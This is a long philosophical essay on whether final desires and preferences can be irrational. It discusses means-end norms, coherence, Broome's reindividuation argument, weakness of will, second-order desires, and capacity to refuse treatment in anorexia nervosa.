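Finlay accepts that someone who thinks all norms depend on desires cannot also believe in a means-end norm that reason imposes. He responds by rejecting the means-end norm. He argues that people must be able to violate a genuine norm of reason, and that it must be reasonable to expect them to comply with it. He thinks no version of the means-end norm meets both conditions.

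Finlay argues that people can violate a norm about desires, but that such a norm is unreasonable. Suppose someone values world peace for its own sake but despairs of achieving it, because she believes the only way is to slaughter half the world's population. A norm that required her either to pursue the slaughter or to stop valuing peace would be absurd. A defender of a requirement on desires could reply, as with the man in pain, that she need only have a faint desire for the means, which her other desires easily outweigh. Finlay's point is more convincing if the norm requires her to act.

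A wide-scope norm about intentions is more reasonable, but Finlay thinks nobody can violate it, because intending an end already consists in being set on doing what one believes the end requires. A smoker might resolve never to smoke again and later light a cigarette. If he planned to quit eventually, one more cigarette is compatible with his plan. If he planned to stop at once and for good, Finlay can't imagine that he still has that intention as he lights up. He must have abandoned it or be deceiving himself, perhaps by thinking that the deadline hasn't passed yet in another time zone.

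Finlay's claim is hard to refute with a counterexample, because he can always say that the intention has lapsed. This is also a reason to be suspicious of it. The smoker may hide the cigarette from his wife, feel that he is failing at something, and throw the packet away five minutes later. It seems natural to explain this by saying that he never stopped intending to quit. In any case, Finlay's argument doesn't carry over to transitivity, because someone can clearly choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

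In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) thinks people do fail to pursue the means to their ends and that something has gone wrong when they do. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. She seems irrational whether or not the car is worth buying.

One explanation is that her end gives her a reason to make an offer. Raz rejects this explanation because it would allow a would-be murderer to give himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill someone. The wide-scope reading is supposed to avoid this result, since it requires only that the murderer either intend to get the poison or give up his plan. Raz doubts that it succeeds. If the murderer has a reason to do one or the other, then he has some reason to get the poison, because getting it is one way of doing what he has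 reason to do. Defenders of the wide-scope reading reply that a reason to avoid a combination need not be a reason for every way of avoiding it.

Raz himself holds that people have reasons to take the means to what is worth doing, whether or not they have made it their end. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old. Having an end adds no reason of this kind. The woman who won't make an offer believes that buying the car is worthwhile, but her capacity to respond to reasons as she sees them has broken down. Raz compares this with other faults in how people deliberate, such as dithering or constantly changing one's mind. He denies that anyone has a reason to avoid contradictions as such.

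If Raz is right, we can fairly criticize an agent for a means-end failure, but this doesn't support the view that rationality demands only coherence. We recognize the failure as a malfunction because we think the person is supposed to respond to reasons, including reasons for having one end rather than another.

### Does coherence matter in itself?

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny asks the more general question of what reason anyone has to avoid an incoherent combination of attitudes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he doubts that there is always such a reason, because people form beliefs on the basis of evidence, not because a belief would fit well with their others. Someone who dropped a well-supported belief merely to make her beliefs fit together would be putting coherence ahead of accuracy. Kolodny thinks that aiming at coherence for its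 own sake looks like a fetish.

He also explains why coherence still seems to matter. On his account, rationality requires someone to have an attitude only when she believes she has conclusive reason for it. So it seems to her that she has a reason to have the attitude, and she mistakes the force of this apparent reason for that of a requirement to be coherent. The explanation works for someone who thinks she ought to get back to work and doesn't intend to. It works less well for the holidaymaker, who may have no beliefs about what she has reason to prefer. It also doesn't explain why other people should criticize an incoherent person whose beliefs they don't share.

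Those who think coherence matters have tried to derive its importance from something else. Korsgaard holds that people need it to be agents at all. Michael Bratman connects it with governing oneself, and others connect it with being intelligible to other people. Defenders of each proposal have to show that incoherence always damages the thing in question and that everyone has a reason to care about the damage, and both are difficult to show. A single cycle of holiday preferences would hardly stop a woman from being an agent or from running her own life, and her friends can understand it once she explains how she compares places.

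Nicholas Southwood, among others, says that the reason to be coherent is basic, so it doesn't need to be derived from anything else. He can point out that it may also be a mistake to look outside morality for a reason to be moral. Critics reply that the demand to be coherent isn't self-evident in the way that some moral demands seem to be.

Bratman's suggestion looks more promising when inconsistency is widespread. Someone with circular preferences about work, friends and where to live would keep undoing what she had done, even if no trader ever took advantage of her. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to direct her own life, and it gets worse the more inconsistent her preferences are. But Bratman's suggestion gives us no grounds for criticizing the man who would rather see the world end than have his finger scratched, since he can govern himself as well as anyone.

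## Whether consistency means anything without limits on ends

The holidaymaker with circular preferences still has one good defense, which is that a week in the mountains when she could have had the seaside is a different option from a week in the mountains when she could have had the city. On that description she has more than three options, and her preferences are no longer circular.

Broome argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* and in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) that, because of this defense, moderate Humeans can keep the rule against cycles only if they give up the claim that no preference is irrational on its own.

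### Maurice stays at home

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. He prefers Rome to a mountaineering trip, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home. Going to Rome instead wouldn't be cowardly, he thinks, since it is a cultured thing to do. So his preferences are:

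home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

This looks like a plain violation of transitivity, yet his reasons make sense. Maurice can explain that he has four outcomes in mind:

home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down mountaineering

No outcome appears twice, so there is no cycle. Philosophers call this move reindividuation, which means dividing up the outcomes more finely than before.

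It is often reasonable to treat the same choice as a different option when the alternatives change. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the only other fruit is the large one. Nobody would call the guest irrational, because taking the large apple and leaving the host the small one is different from taking it and leaving her an orange.

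But anyone can redescribe outcomes in this way. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. These preferences seem silly. But if Herb counts "Fiat, having turned down Renault" and "Fiat, having turned down Volkswagen" as two outcomes, his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

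### The argument in steps

Broome's argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can remove any cycle by treating an option as a different outcome depending on what the person turned down for it.
2. So transitivity forbids nothing unless some of these outcomes must count as the same, or the person must be indifferent between them.
3. A rule about which outcomes these are has to say when it is irrational not to be indifferent.
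4. Such a rule limits preferences by their content.
5. A Humean can't accept a limit of that kind, because she thinks a person may prefer anything to anything else if her other preferences are consistent with it.
6. So a moderate Humean must either let transitivity forbid nothing, which makes her an extreme Humean, or accept the rule and stop being a Humean.

Broome calls a difference between outcomes a "justifier" if it makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He states his own rule in two ways, which he thinks are roughly equivalent. In the first, outcomes count as different only if they differ by a justifier. In the second, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ by a justifier.

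Either version would restore the rule against cycles. If Maurice had to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, his preferences among the four outcomes would form a cycle again. But Broome doesn't say he must be indifferent. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice has a justifier, though Herb presumably doesn't.

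### Can we remove every cycle?

Step 1 is correct. Given any list of options, suppose someone has a preference between each pair. If we rename each option to include what she turned down for it, each renamed outcome belongs to exactly one choice. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, and no two of hers do, so her preferences cannot violate it.

This maneuver creates a problem for decision theorists, though perhaps not for Maurice, who never claimed to have a utility function. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, points out that the proof of the utility theorem needs the same outcome to be available as a prize in many different lotteries. "Home, having turned down Rome" can't be a prize in a lottery that someone offers Maurice as an alternative to mountaineering. If every outcome includes the choice it came from, the lotteries that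 the theorem requires don't exist. Wedgwood thinks this is fatal to the view that utility is just a summary of how a person ranks things.

Step 2 needs a qualification. Maurice would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go to Rome, and he would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. So transitivity still requires him to prefer staying home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. He could never face that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, staying home would mean turning it down. Broome allows for this by limiting his conclusion to "practical" preferences, which are preferences between things a person could choose between.

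Whether the remaining preferences matter depends on what a preference is. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition from economics, on which preferring A to B means that you would choose A if you had a choice between them. He says he adopts it only to make progress, and that it needs fixing to allow for indifference. On this definition, it is hard to see what it would mean for Maurice to prefer one thing to another if he could never choose between them.

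But people do seem to have such preferences. Suppose Maurice is waiting for the phone to ring. If one friend calls, she will invite him to Rome, and he will decline and stay at home. If another friend calls, he will suggest mountaineering, and Maurice will go. Maurice can hope for one call rather than the other even though he can't choose who calls. If he hopes for the mountaineering call, he violates transitivity even if outcomes are divided up his way. So transitivity still rules out some preferences, though not ones that his choices would reveal.

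### Taking the agent's word for it

One reply to Broome, which Filipović discusses, is that he expects decision theory to choose between descriptions of the options, which it was never meant to do. The theory starts from a description that already includes everything the person cares about. Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and therefore irrational, if that description has three outcomes, but not if it has four. He can't say that both descriptions are complete, but decision theory can't settle which one is. On this view, we need a separate theory of how to describe decisions, and Broome's problem belongs there.

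This seems right about decision theory. We need to know how someone understands her options before we can tell whether she is consistent. In a well-known experiment, people preferred saving 200 of 600 patients for certain to a gamble, but preferred the same gamble to letting 400 die for certain. These preferences are inconsistent only if they cared only about how many patients lived and died.

But moderate Humeanism is a view about when people are irrational, and the reply only moves the difficulty to the theory of description. If that theory allows any description a person gives, Herb can list his four outcomes and count as consistent. If it rules out some sincere descriptions, it must include the claim that certain differences shouldn't matter to him. As Filipović says, that claim would be normative and doesn't follow from the requirements of consistency.

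### What the agent actually cares about

A Humean might do better to judge Maurice's preferences by whether he really cares about the difference. The philosopher James Dreier proposes something similar. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about any such difference, Dreier would call his preferences irrational.

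We can ask the holidaymaker the same question. Once she is in the mountains, does it matter to her whether she turned down the seaside or the city? Suppose she says it doesn't, and says the same about the other two places. Then she is indifferent between the outcomes she would need to distinguish to avoid a cycle, so her preferences are cyclic after all. This seems to block Broome's argument at step 3, because her own attitudes make the outcomes count as the same for her, without any rule about when indifference is rationally required.

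Broome could answer that she is free to start caring. If she did, her choices could stay the same, so the norm still doesn't forbid any pattern of choices. This is true, but the means-end requirement doesn't forbid any either. As *Can a Humean be moderate?* states it, it is irrational to prefer one act to another if you prefer the result of the other and have no intrinsic preference between the acts themselves. Someone can satisfy this requirement whatever she does, as long as she wants to do it for its own sake. Most of us don't conclude that the requirement is empty, because people often have no such desire.

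Filipović thinks that any standard based on the agent's own interests will be too permissive. People whose preferences form a cycle value an option differently depending on what they compare it with, and they usually have some reason for this. If that reason is enough to make the option count as two different options, hardly anyone will count as inconsistent.

But a person's reasons can depend on the comparison without her caring what she turned down. The holidaymaker's reasons for choosing the mountains depend on what she compares them with, but they are all facts about the places. She may not care whether she gave up the seaside or the city. We could find out whether she does by asking what she hopes for, or whether she would mind learning that she had misremembered the alternative. If preferences were only dispositions to choose, we would have no such evidence, and Filipović's objection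 would be much stronger.

Herb is harder to assess. If he wants only a high return, what he turned down doesn't matter to him in itself, and a Humean can criticize him. But if he hates owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, and would hate it even if both did equally well, he wants something besides a high return. In that case he is as consistent as Maurice, and a Humean can't criticize him.

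People who have never thought about the question pose another problem. Wedgwood argues that rationality demands less of dispositions than of actual attitudes. Someone might be disposed to be 70% confident that it will rain and also disposed to be 40% confident that it won't. This isn't clearly irrational if they never have both levels of confidence at the same time. Similarly, the holidaymaker might only be disposed to say that it makes no difference what she turned down. If nobody has ever asked her, it is less clear that she is irrational now.

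So I think the norm keeps some force, because it applies to people who really are indifferent to what they turned down. But a Humean who relies on it can't tell from people's choices alone that they are irrational.

 The charge has to rest on what else she wants, hopes for and is indifferent to.

### Which differences should count?

A moderate Humean who rejects this reply needs another rule about which outcomes count as the same, and Broome's isn't easy to apply. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice has no worries about cowardice, but if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down a trip to see some. If feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons isn't one too. If it isn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him. Broome would ask whether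 the feeling makes staying at home worse, but Filipović thinks we can't answer that without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcomes as different.

This is a problem for Broome's positive view, but it doesn't help the Humean much. The only claim in steps 4 and 5 is that any rule requiring indifference limits what people may want for its own sake, and this seems right whatever the details are. Telling Herb that he must not care what he turned down is the same kind of claim as telling someone that he must not be indifferent to pain on certain days of the week.

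Filipović proposes dividing outcomes less finely. Outcomes would be things a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Staying home would then be the same outcome whatever the alternatives were, though a stolen hundred dollars could still differ from a hundred dollars received as a gift. Money pumps also need outcomes to be described this way, because a trader deals in trips and shares regardless of what the customer turned down.

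On this description Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and so are those of Sen's polite guest. Filipović doesn't want to call these preferences irrational, so he denies that transitivity is a requirement on everyone. He suggests that the requirements of rationality vary from one domain to another, and borrows an idea from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that a way of choosing is rational if it performs well in its environment. If Maurice would be content with any of his three options, he can take the first one he is offered and avoid going round the cycle that his preferences still form.

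The proposal fits our judgments about Maurice and the guest, but it gives up a central part of moderate Humeanism. It also seems to excuse the holidaymaker, because Filipović allows intransitive preferences when people compare options on two or more counts, as the holidaymaker does. And it is unclear how to measure performance in her case. Because her preferences are circular, we can't check whether a way of picking holidays gets her what she prefers, as we can check whether a way of picking shares makes money. Filipović describes the proposal as a brief draft that needs further work.

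### Is inconsistency still the only fair criticism?

If Broome is right, a critic can't call the holidaymaker inconsistent without assuming that it would be irrational for her to care what she turned down. She can reply, as the grass counter did, that this is only the critic's opinion. A Humean who accepts this reply could stop criticizing either of them and become an extreme Humean. Anyone who finds extreme Humeanism incredible has to admit that rationality rules out at least some final preferences. But it may be irrational to care whether you turned down Renault or Volkswagen without it being irrational to count grass, so a critic of the grass counter would still have to explain what is wrong with counting grass.

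If Broome is wrong because people's own attitudes settle which outcomes count as the same, a Humean can still criticize the holidaymaker without saying anything about what is worth wanting. But it doesn't follow that inconsistency is the only fair criticism of what people want. Someone who thinks counting grass isn't worth wanting for its own sake can agree with the Humean about the holidaymaker, and the Humean would need a separate argument to show that this person is wrong about the grass.

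## Desires that conflict with a person's own judgement

The grass counter could dismiss his critics because he didn't share their low opinion of counting. Many people can't dismiss criticism of their desires this way, because they agree with it. A man wants another cigarette but thinks he would be a fool to have one. A woman wants to read her former husband's messages to his new wife but thinks nothing in them is worth her time. This kind of conflict is probably the most common reason people call a desire irrational. It should also appeal to Humeans as a reason, since it doesn't depend on anyone else's view of what is worth wanting.

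### Can a feeling be irrational?

Some people think that even this criticism is confused, and they often have a kind of bullying in mind. A woman walking home after dinner wants to stop for ice cream. Her partner points out that it is bad for her and that the money would do more good if she gave it away. She agrees but still wants ice cream, and he tells her that this is irrational. Her defenders argue roughly as follows:

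1. A belief can be irrational because it can be false or badly supported, and an action can be irrational because it can defeat the person's own goals.
2. A want is neither a belief nor an action. It is something a person feels, like hunger or heat.
3. So reason can assess what she believes about the ice cream and whether she should buy it, but not whether she should want it.

On the view that final desires can't be irrational, a person's inferences and actions still can be. Suppose a woman wants her partner to wash the dishes sometimes, even though he earns five times as much as she does and could pay someone else to wash them. Her desire can't be irrational on this view, but it may be irrational for her to infer that he doesn't love her unless he washes them, or to give him an ultimatum that ends a relationship she values.

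Her defenders also reject the charge of inconsistency. They say it treats a person as a single unit, when one part of her may want ice cream and another may want to lose weight. In their view, each part is consistent, and nothing requires the two to agree.

This is sensible advice about how to treat one's partner, but the argument is weaker. Unlike a pang of hunger, a desire is always for something, and it need not involve any feeling. The point about parts would also make contradictory beliefs rational. Someone might say that part of her believes the plane is safe and part believes it will crash, but we wouldn't conclude that it is rational to believe both. Talk of parts best fits pro tanto desires, which can conflict without any fault. It doesn't defend someone who, after weighing everything, prefers what she thinks she shouldn't have.

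### Weakness of will

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is the obvious counterexample to the view that desires can't be irrational. Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) gives the now usual definition. A person's action is weak-willed if she does it intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly does this, and suggests that nearby pleasures look larger than they are. Most philosophers now think that people do it often.

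But Davidson's definition is about actions, and someone could accept that weak-willed actions are irrational without accepting that any desires are. Suppose the smoker has run out of cigarettes and the shops are shut. He lies awake wanting a cigarette more than he wants to stay off them, though he judges that staying off them would be better. He can't get a cigarette, so he does nothing weak-willed, and if he is irrational, it must be because of what he wants.

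Someone who thinks wants are only feelings will say that a smoker who craves a cigarette but wants to quit has two conflicting feelings. The craving comes with an expectation that a cigarette would soon make him feel better, and the wish to quit comes with an expectation that he would regret smoking. Both expectations are correct, so it isn't clear why we should side with the wish to quit. It might even be the less admirable of the two, if he wants to quit mainly because he is afraid of what his colleagues think of smokers.

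To answer this, we need to explain why the smoker's judgment has more authority than his craving. The Humean reply to Korsgaard doesn't explain that, because Sinhababu measures rationality by the standing strength of a person's desires, not by what the person judges best.

### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain the difference in terms of desires alone. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. He was most interested in second-order volitions. A person has one when he wants a particular desire to move him to act, which is more than wanting to have the desire. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving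 to make him take it.

Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. He wants to act on the desire not to take it. When he acts on the craving instead, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug, even though the craving was in his own mind. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

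The smoker resembles the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt's account gives a fairly clear sense to the complaint that a desire isn't really one's own. But Frankfurt was writing about free will, and his account doesn't by itself show that the craving is irrational. A second-order desire is also a desire, and it may be the one at fault. Suppose a boy who loves painting has come to want not to love it because his father despises artists. This conflict doesn't by itself show that his love of painting is the desire at fault.

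Piper raises a similar objection in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*. If we can assess desires only by further desires, she asks, why should we treat desires at any particular level as authoritative? We could always ask about the next level up, and then it is hard to see how anyone could decide with conviction. Frankfurt thought a person could stop the questions by identifying decisively with one of his desires. People do this, but the desire they identify with can still be foolish.

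### Valuing and wanting

The American philosopher Gary Watson disagreed with Frankfurt. In *Free Agency* (1975), he argued that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Their answers express what they value, which can differ from what they want. Watson's examples include a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. The mother sees nothing in favor of drowning the child, not even a little value that other considerations outweigh.

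Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, distinguish valuing from wanting in much the same way. They hold that to value something is to think that it matters, whether or not one wants it. A person can want something that she considers unimportant, or wish that she didn't want it. They add that values usually change slowly and that people can cite them to justify a decision as well as to explain it.

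This gives the smoker's judgment a different role from his craving, since only his judgment is an answer to the question of what he should do. Piper doubts that this settles which should prevail. If reason and desire are separate sources of motivation, as Watson says, we can still ask which ought to take precedence when they conflict. Watson later conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that a person can wholeheartedly do something she doesn't judge to be best. For example, someone who cheerfully stays at a party until four in the morning may think she should have gone home, yet not regard her desire to stay as an alien force.

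Humeans can use the distinction too. In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Hubin considers "alien desires", which the person who has them doesn't identify with. He finds them the most compelling objection to the standard Humean view that every basic desire gives a reason for acting. Basing reasons only on a person's values would avoid the objection, but someone who suddenly feels like walking home by a different street would then have no reason to do so, because she doesn't value that street. Hubin therefore suggests that people have reason to satisfy any desire that doesn't conflict with their values, which includes the harmless whim but not the mother's urge.

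Hubin takes values to be contingent facts about the person, as desires are, so he doesn't think he has abandoned Humeanism. He still holds that no basic desire is irrational in itself. On his view, the mother has no reason to act on her urge, but this isn't a criticism of her for having it.

### A requirement to want what one thinks worth wanting

A more direct way to criticize the desire is to add to the requirements of structural rationality. Two additions seem natural:

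- if you believe you have a reason to do something, you have some desire to do it;
- if you believe you ought to do something, you desire to do it more than any alternative.

The sleepless smoker violates the requirement about what he ought to do. The mother may violate neither requirement, because she wants to keep her child safe far more than she wants to drown it. To criticize her urge, we would need a stronger requirement that also forbids wanting what one believes there is no reason to want. That isn't absurd, since people say something similar about a man who is terrified of flying although he is sure it is safe. His fear may be involuntary and may not be a serious fault, but it doesn't fit his own view of the danger.

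Like other structural requirements, these could apply to a saint or a gangster. But they go beyond moderate Humeanism because they compare a person's desires with their judgments about reasons. The man in Hume's example, who prefers what he acknowledges is his lesser good, doesn't necessarily violate these requirements, because he may not believe that he ought to choose the greater good.

If a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass thinks that this is a fine way to live, he meets the requirements that desires match a person's own judgement. He violates them only if he agrees with his critics and wants to count anyway.

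### When the judgment is wrong

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft. His conscience tells him that he is wronging Jim's owner, who never did him any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong because he is too weak to do right.

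Huck's lie is weak-willed by Davidson's definition, but Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that he acts for good reasons. During their time on the river, Huck has seen that Jim has hopes and fears like his own. He never concludes that Jim is a person whom nobody may own, but his desire not to betray Jim is a response to the facts that support that conclusion.

Arpaly gives a more ordinary example, one that doesn't involve an obvious wrong like slavery, in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000). Emily has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In the program she becomes restless and unmotivated because it doesn't suit her, though she hasn't realized this. She leaves and accuses herself of giving in to a whim. Arpaly thinks Emily may be more rational in leaving than she would have been if she had followed her judgment and stayed.

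The proposed requirements can accommodate both cases if we read them as wide-scope. They then forbid Huck to combine the belief that he ought to turn Jim in with a stronger desire to protect him. Huck is incoherent because he has both, but he can comply by giving up the belief, and he would be worse in every other way if he became coherent by wanting to betray his friend. But on this reading, a conflict between desire and judgment never shows that the desire is at fault. To say that the smoker should lose his craving and Huck should keep his reluctance, we have to say that the smoker is right about cigarettes and Huck is wrong about Jim. Humeans hoped to do without such claims about what is worth wanting.

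One might reply that the person herself can't make this choice. As long as Emily believes she ought to stay, wanting to leave will look to her like a mistake. But she knows her judgments are fallible, so if she has felt miserable in the laboratory every day for a year, she can treat this as evidence about whether she should be there.

### Thinness and survival

Anorexia nervosa is a potentially fatal eating disorder in which a person has an intense fear of gaining weight and restricts what she eats until her weight is dangerously low. People who treat it have had to ask what is wrong with a desire that may seem more important to the patient than staying alive.

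Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients a standard test of competence to make treatment decisions, which mostly measures understanding and reasoning. In the interviews, they found difficulties in thinking, but also changes in what the patients valued. Patients described caring less about other parts of life and coming to see the illness as part of who they were. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which draws on this line of research, being thin can come to matter more to a patient than life. Tan and her colleagues called such values "pathological values" and concluded that the usual legal tests of competence may miss them.

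Ten patients are too few to show how common this is. Later interviews suggest that many patients are more divided than the phrase "pathological values" implies. Hope, Tan and colleagues interviewed patients aged 15 to 26 for *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (2013) and found substantial inner conflict and changing preferences and beliefs. Anxiety could dominate a decision, so that the reasons a patient gave weren't what had moved her. Tan, Stewart and others report in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010) that all 29 young women they interviewed thought it right to override a refusal of treatment when necessary to save life. Many had resisted such treatment themselves and were grateful afterwards.

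A patient's desire to be thin may or may not conflict with her judgment. One patient may judge that she ought to eat and find that she can't, much like the unwilling addict. Another may change her mind from one day to the next, so she has no settled judgment for her desire to conflict with. A third may sincerely think that thinness is worth the risk. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, participants described extreme thinness as a symbol of self-control, hard work and achievement, though they also said that the illness kept them from living up to some of the values they held about other people. If the third patient values thinness above everything, she meets the requirement to want most what she believes she ought to pursue.

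### How the law tests a decision

Courts in England and Wales have to decide when doctors may override a refusal of treatment, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to let them do this without ruling on whether the patient wants the right things. The Act presumes that an adult can make her own decisions. It also states that an unwise decision is not enough to show that she can't. She lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to do at least one of four things:

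- understand the relevant information;
- retain it;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
- communicate the decision.

Patients with anorexia often do well on understanding, memory and communication, so court cases about their capacity tend to depend on whether they can use or weigh information. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* describes three cases in which judges found that the patient lacked capacity. In one, the judge said that the patient's compulsion to keep calories out of her body had become "the card that trumps all others". *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a note by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes a 2023 case in which the court found an intelligent woman incapable of making decisions about food and drink, even though she knew that she would certainly die if she went on eating so little.

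It is hard to distinguish being unable to weigh something from giving it very little weight. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may also have one consideration that trumps all the others, and the law lets her refuse. The judge in the trump-card case had some evidence that fear was preventing the patient from thinking about the question. She had been smiling and laughing in a conversation until someone mentioned weight gain, and then she began to cry. But another judge spoke of a patient's "inappropriate indifference to matters of life and death". Calling indifference inappropriate implies that the patient ought to care more about staying alive, which is much closer to a ruling on her values.

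It would also be circular to take a patient's refusal as proof that the illness has disabled her judgment, and the diagnosis alone doesn't prove this either. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 adult women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity.

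Harcarik and colleagues propose asking whether a patient is able to value at all, rather than judging the content of her values. On their account, she must have values and be able to access them, reason with them about what to do, and act on the result. A severely depressed patient who doesn't care whether she lives or dies may have no values that bear on the decision. In someone terrified of needles, fear may block access to the values that favor treatment. They would find a patient incapable only if the impairment was substantial and came from a dysfunction of the mind or brain, because otherwise doctors might mistake unusual values for an inability to value.

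This works well for the patient who wants to recover but can't make herself eat. It is harder to apply to the patient who really has come to value thinness above survival, since she may be reasoning from that value and acting on it.

### Irrational, ill or not truly hers

The patient who judges that she ought to eat but wants even more to stay thin is irrational. Her attitudes conflict, and unlike in Huck's case, nearly everyone will think that she should keep the judgment. If a patient's judgment agrees with her desire, she is not incoherent unless she has other attitudes that count against the desire. For instance, she may believe that she is fat when she is starving, but then we can criticize the belief.

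Many people would say instead that the desire isn't truly hers. Tan, Doll and colleagues (2008) found in *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* that 72% of the psychiatrists they surveyed agreed that refusing treatment is due to the illness's influence and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* sets out one argument for this view, which is that the illness causes her to overvalue thinness and she is likely to stop doing so when she recovers.

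This gives her doctors good reason to think she may later be glad they intervened, as many of the women in the 2010 interviews were. But a desire can depend on a temporary condition and still be a person's own. Someone in love may want things that she will find baffling in five years. If the patient has been ill since she was 13, her true wishes are also unclear, because there is no earlier adult self to compare her with. People may be readier to call her desire for thinness inauthentic than her desire to recover because they already think recovery is worth wanting and starvation isn't.

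Calling her "ill" is easier to defend. The word describes her condition, helps predict what she will want if treatment succeeds, and indicates to her doctors that there is something to treat. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with preferring thinness to life. If a healthy person had the same preference, with no false beliefs and no fear of food, most people would still think she was making a terrible mistake. To explain why, they would have to say that thinness isn't worth dying for.

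## Final desires that look irrational in themselves

If a healthy, well-informed person who prefers thinness to life is irrational, the fault must lie in the preference itself. Philosophers who think a preference can be irrational in itself usually argue from invented characters, whose desires are so strange that readers are supposed to see at once that something is wrong with them.

### What a critic has to show

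According to Hubin, a desire is intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality doesn't depend on anything outside the desire, including any contingent fact about the person who has it. Such a desire would be irrational in anyone. Suppose a man's desire to collect stamps is irrational only because he believes that stamps are cursed. Someone without this belief could have the same desire and be rational, so the desire isn't intrinsically irrational.

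Hubin also wants the fault to make a difference to what people should do. Normally, wanting something for its own sake helps make it rational to pursue it. He calls a desire "rationally impotent" if it doesn't do this. He concludes that no final desire is impotent for a reason unconnected with its effects, as long as it is logically possible to satisfy it.

Hubin leaves out impossible desires because he thinks they raise a different problem. A mathematician may want to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, has no proof. It is rational for her to try, given her beliefs, but given the facts, her desire gives her no reason to act, because nothing she could do would satisfy it. A desire for something both to happen and not to happen is harder to defend, even given the person's own beliefs. Hubin says that we can barely work out what such a person wants, and that she will obviously be disappointed.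 Even if that desire is irrational, it doesn't help a critic of Hume's man, because his desire would be easy to satisfy with the right weapons.

### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe suggested an experiment for anyone who thinks that people can want anything. He should tell someone that he wants a saucer of mud and, if she asks what for, say that he doesn't want it for anything. She won't understand him until he says what is desirable about having the mud. Anscombe used the example to argue that wanting something involves seeing some good in it. If she is right, we can't yet make sense of the claim that a person wants a saucer of mud if he sees nothing good in it, so he doesn't have a foolish desire for it.

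The philosopher Richard Norman went further and treated "unintelligible" and "irrational" as two words for the same fault. Hubin replies by separating several things we might fail to understand about a woman, whom he calls Scarlet, who wants only a saucer of mud:

- We may not know what would satisfy her, since owning the mud is different from holding it. We could find out without learning of any further purpose.
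- We may not know how she came to want it. But we can understand a belief without knowing its cause.
- We may be unable to sympathize. If she said that the mud came from her old home and reminded her of it, we would see what it meant to her.
- We may know of no reason for her desire. But Hubin thinks that no final desire has a reason behind it, including the desire to avoid pain.

He concludes that Scarlet has a reason to hold the mud if she wants to, even if no one else can see the appeal.

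The last of his four points is the weakest. Someone who wants to avoid a burn "because it hurts" has an answer that, like the sunset watcher's, doesn't mention a further goal, while Scarlet has no such answer. Hubin can say that "because it hurts" only reports something nearly everyone dislikes, but Norman would say that it gives a reason, and this is what they disagree about.

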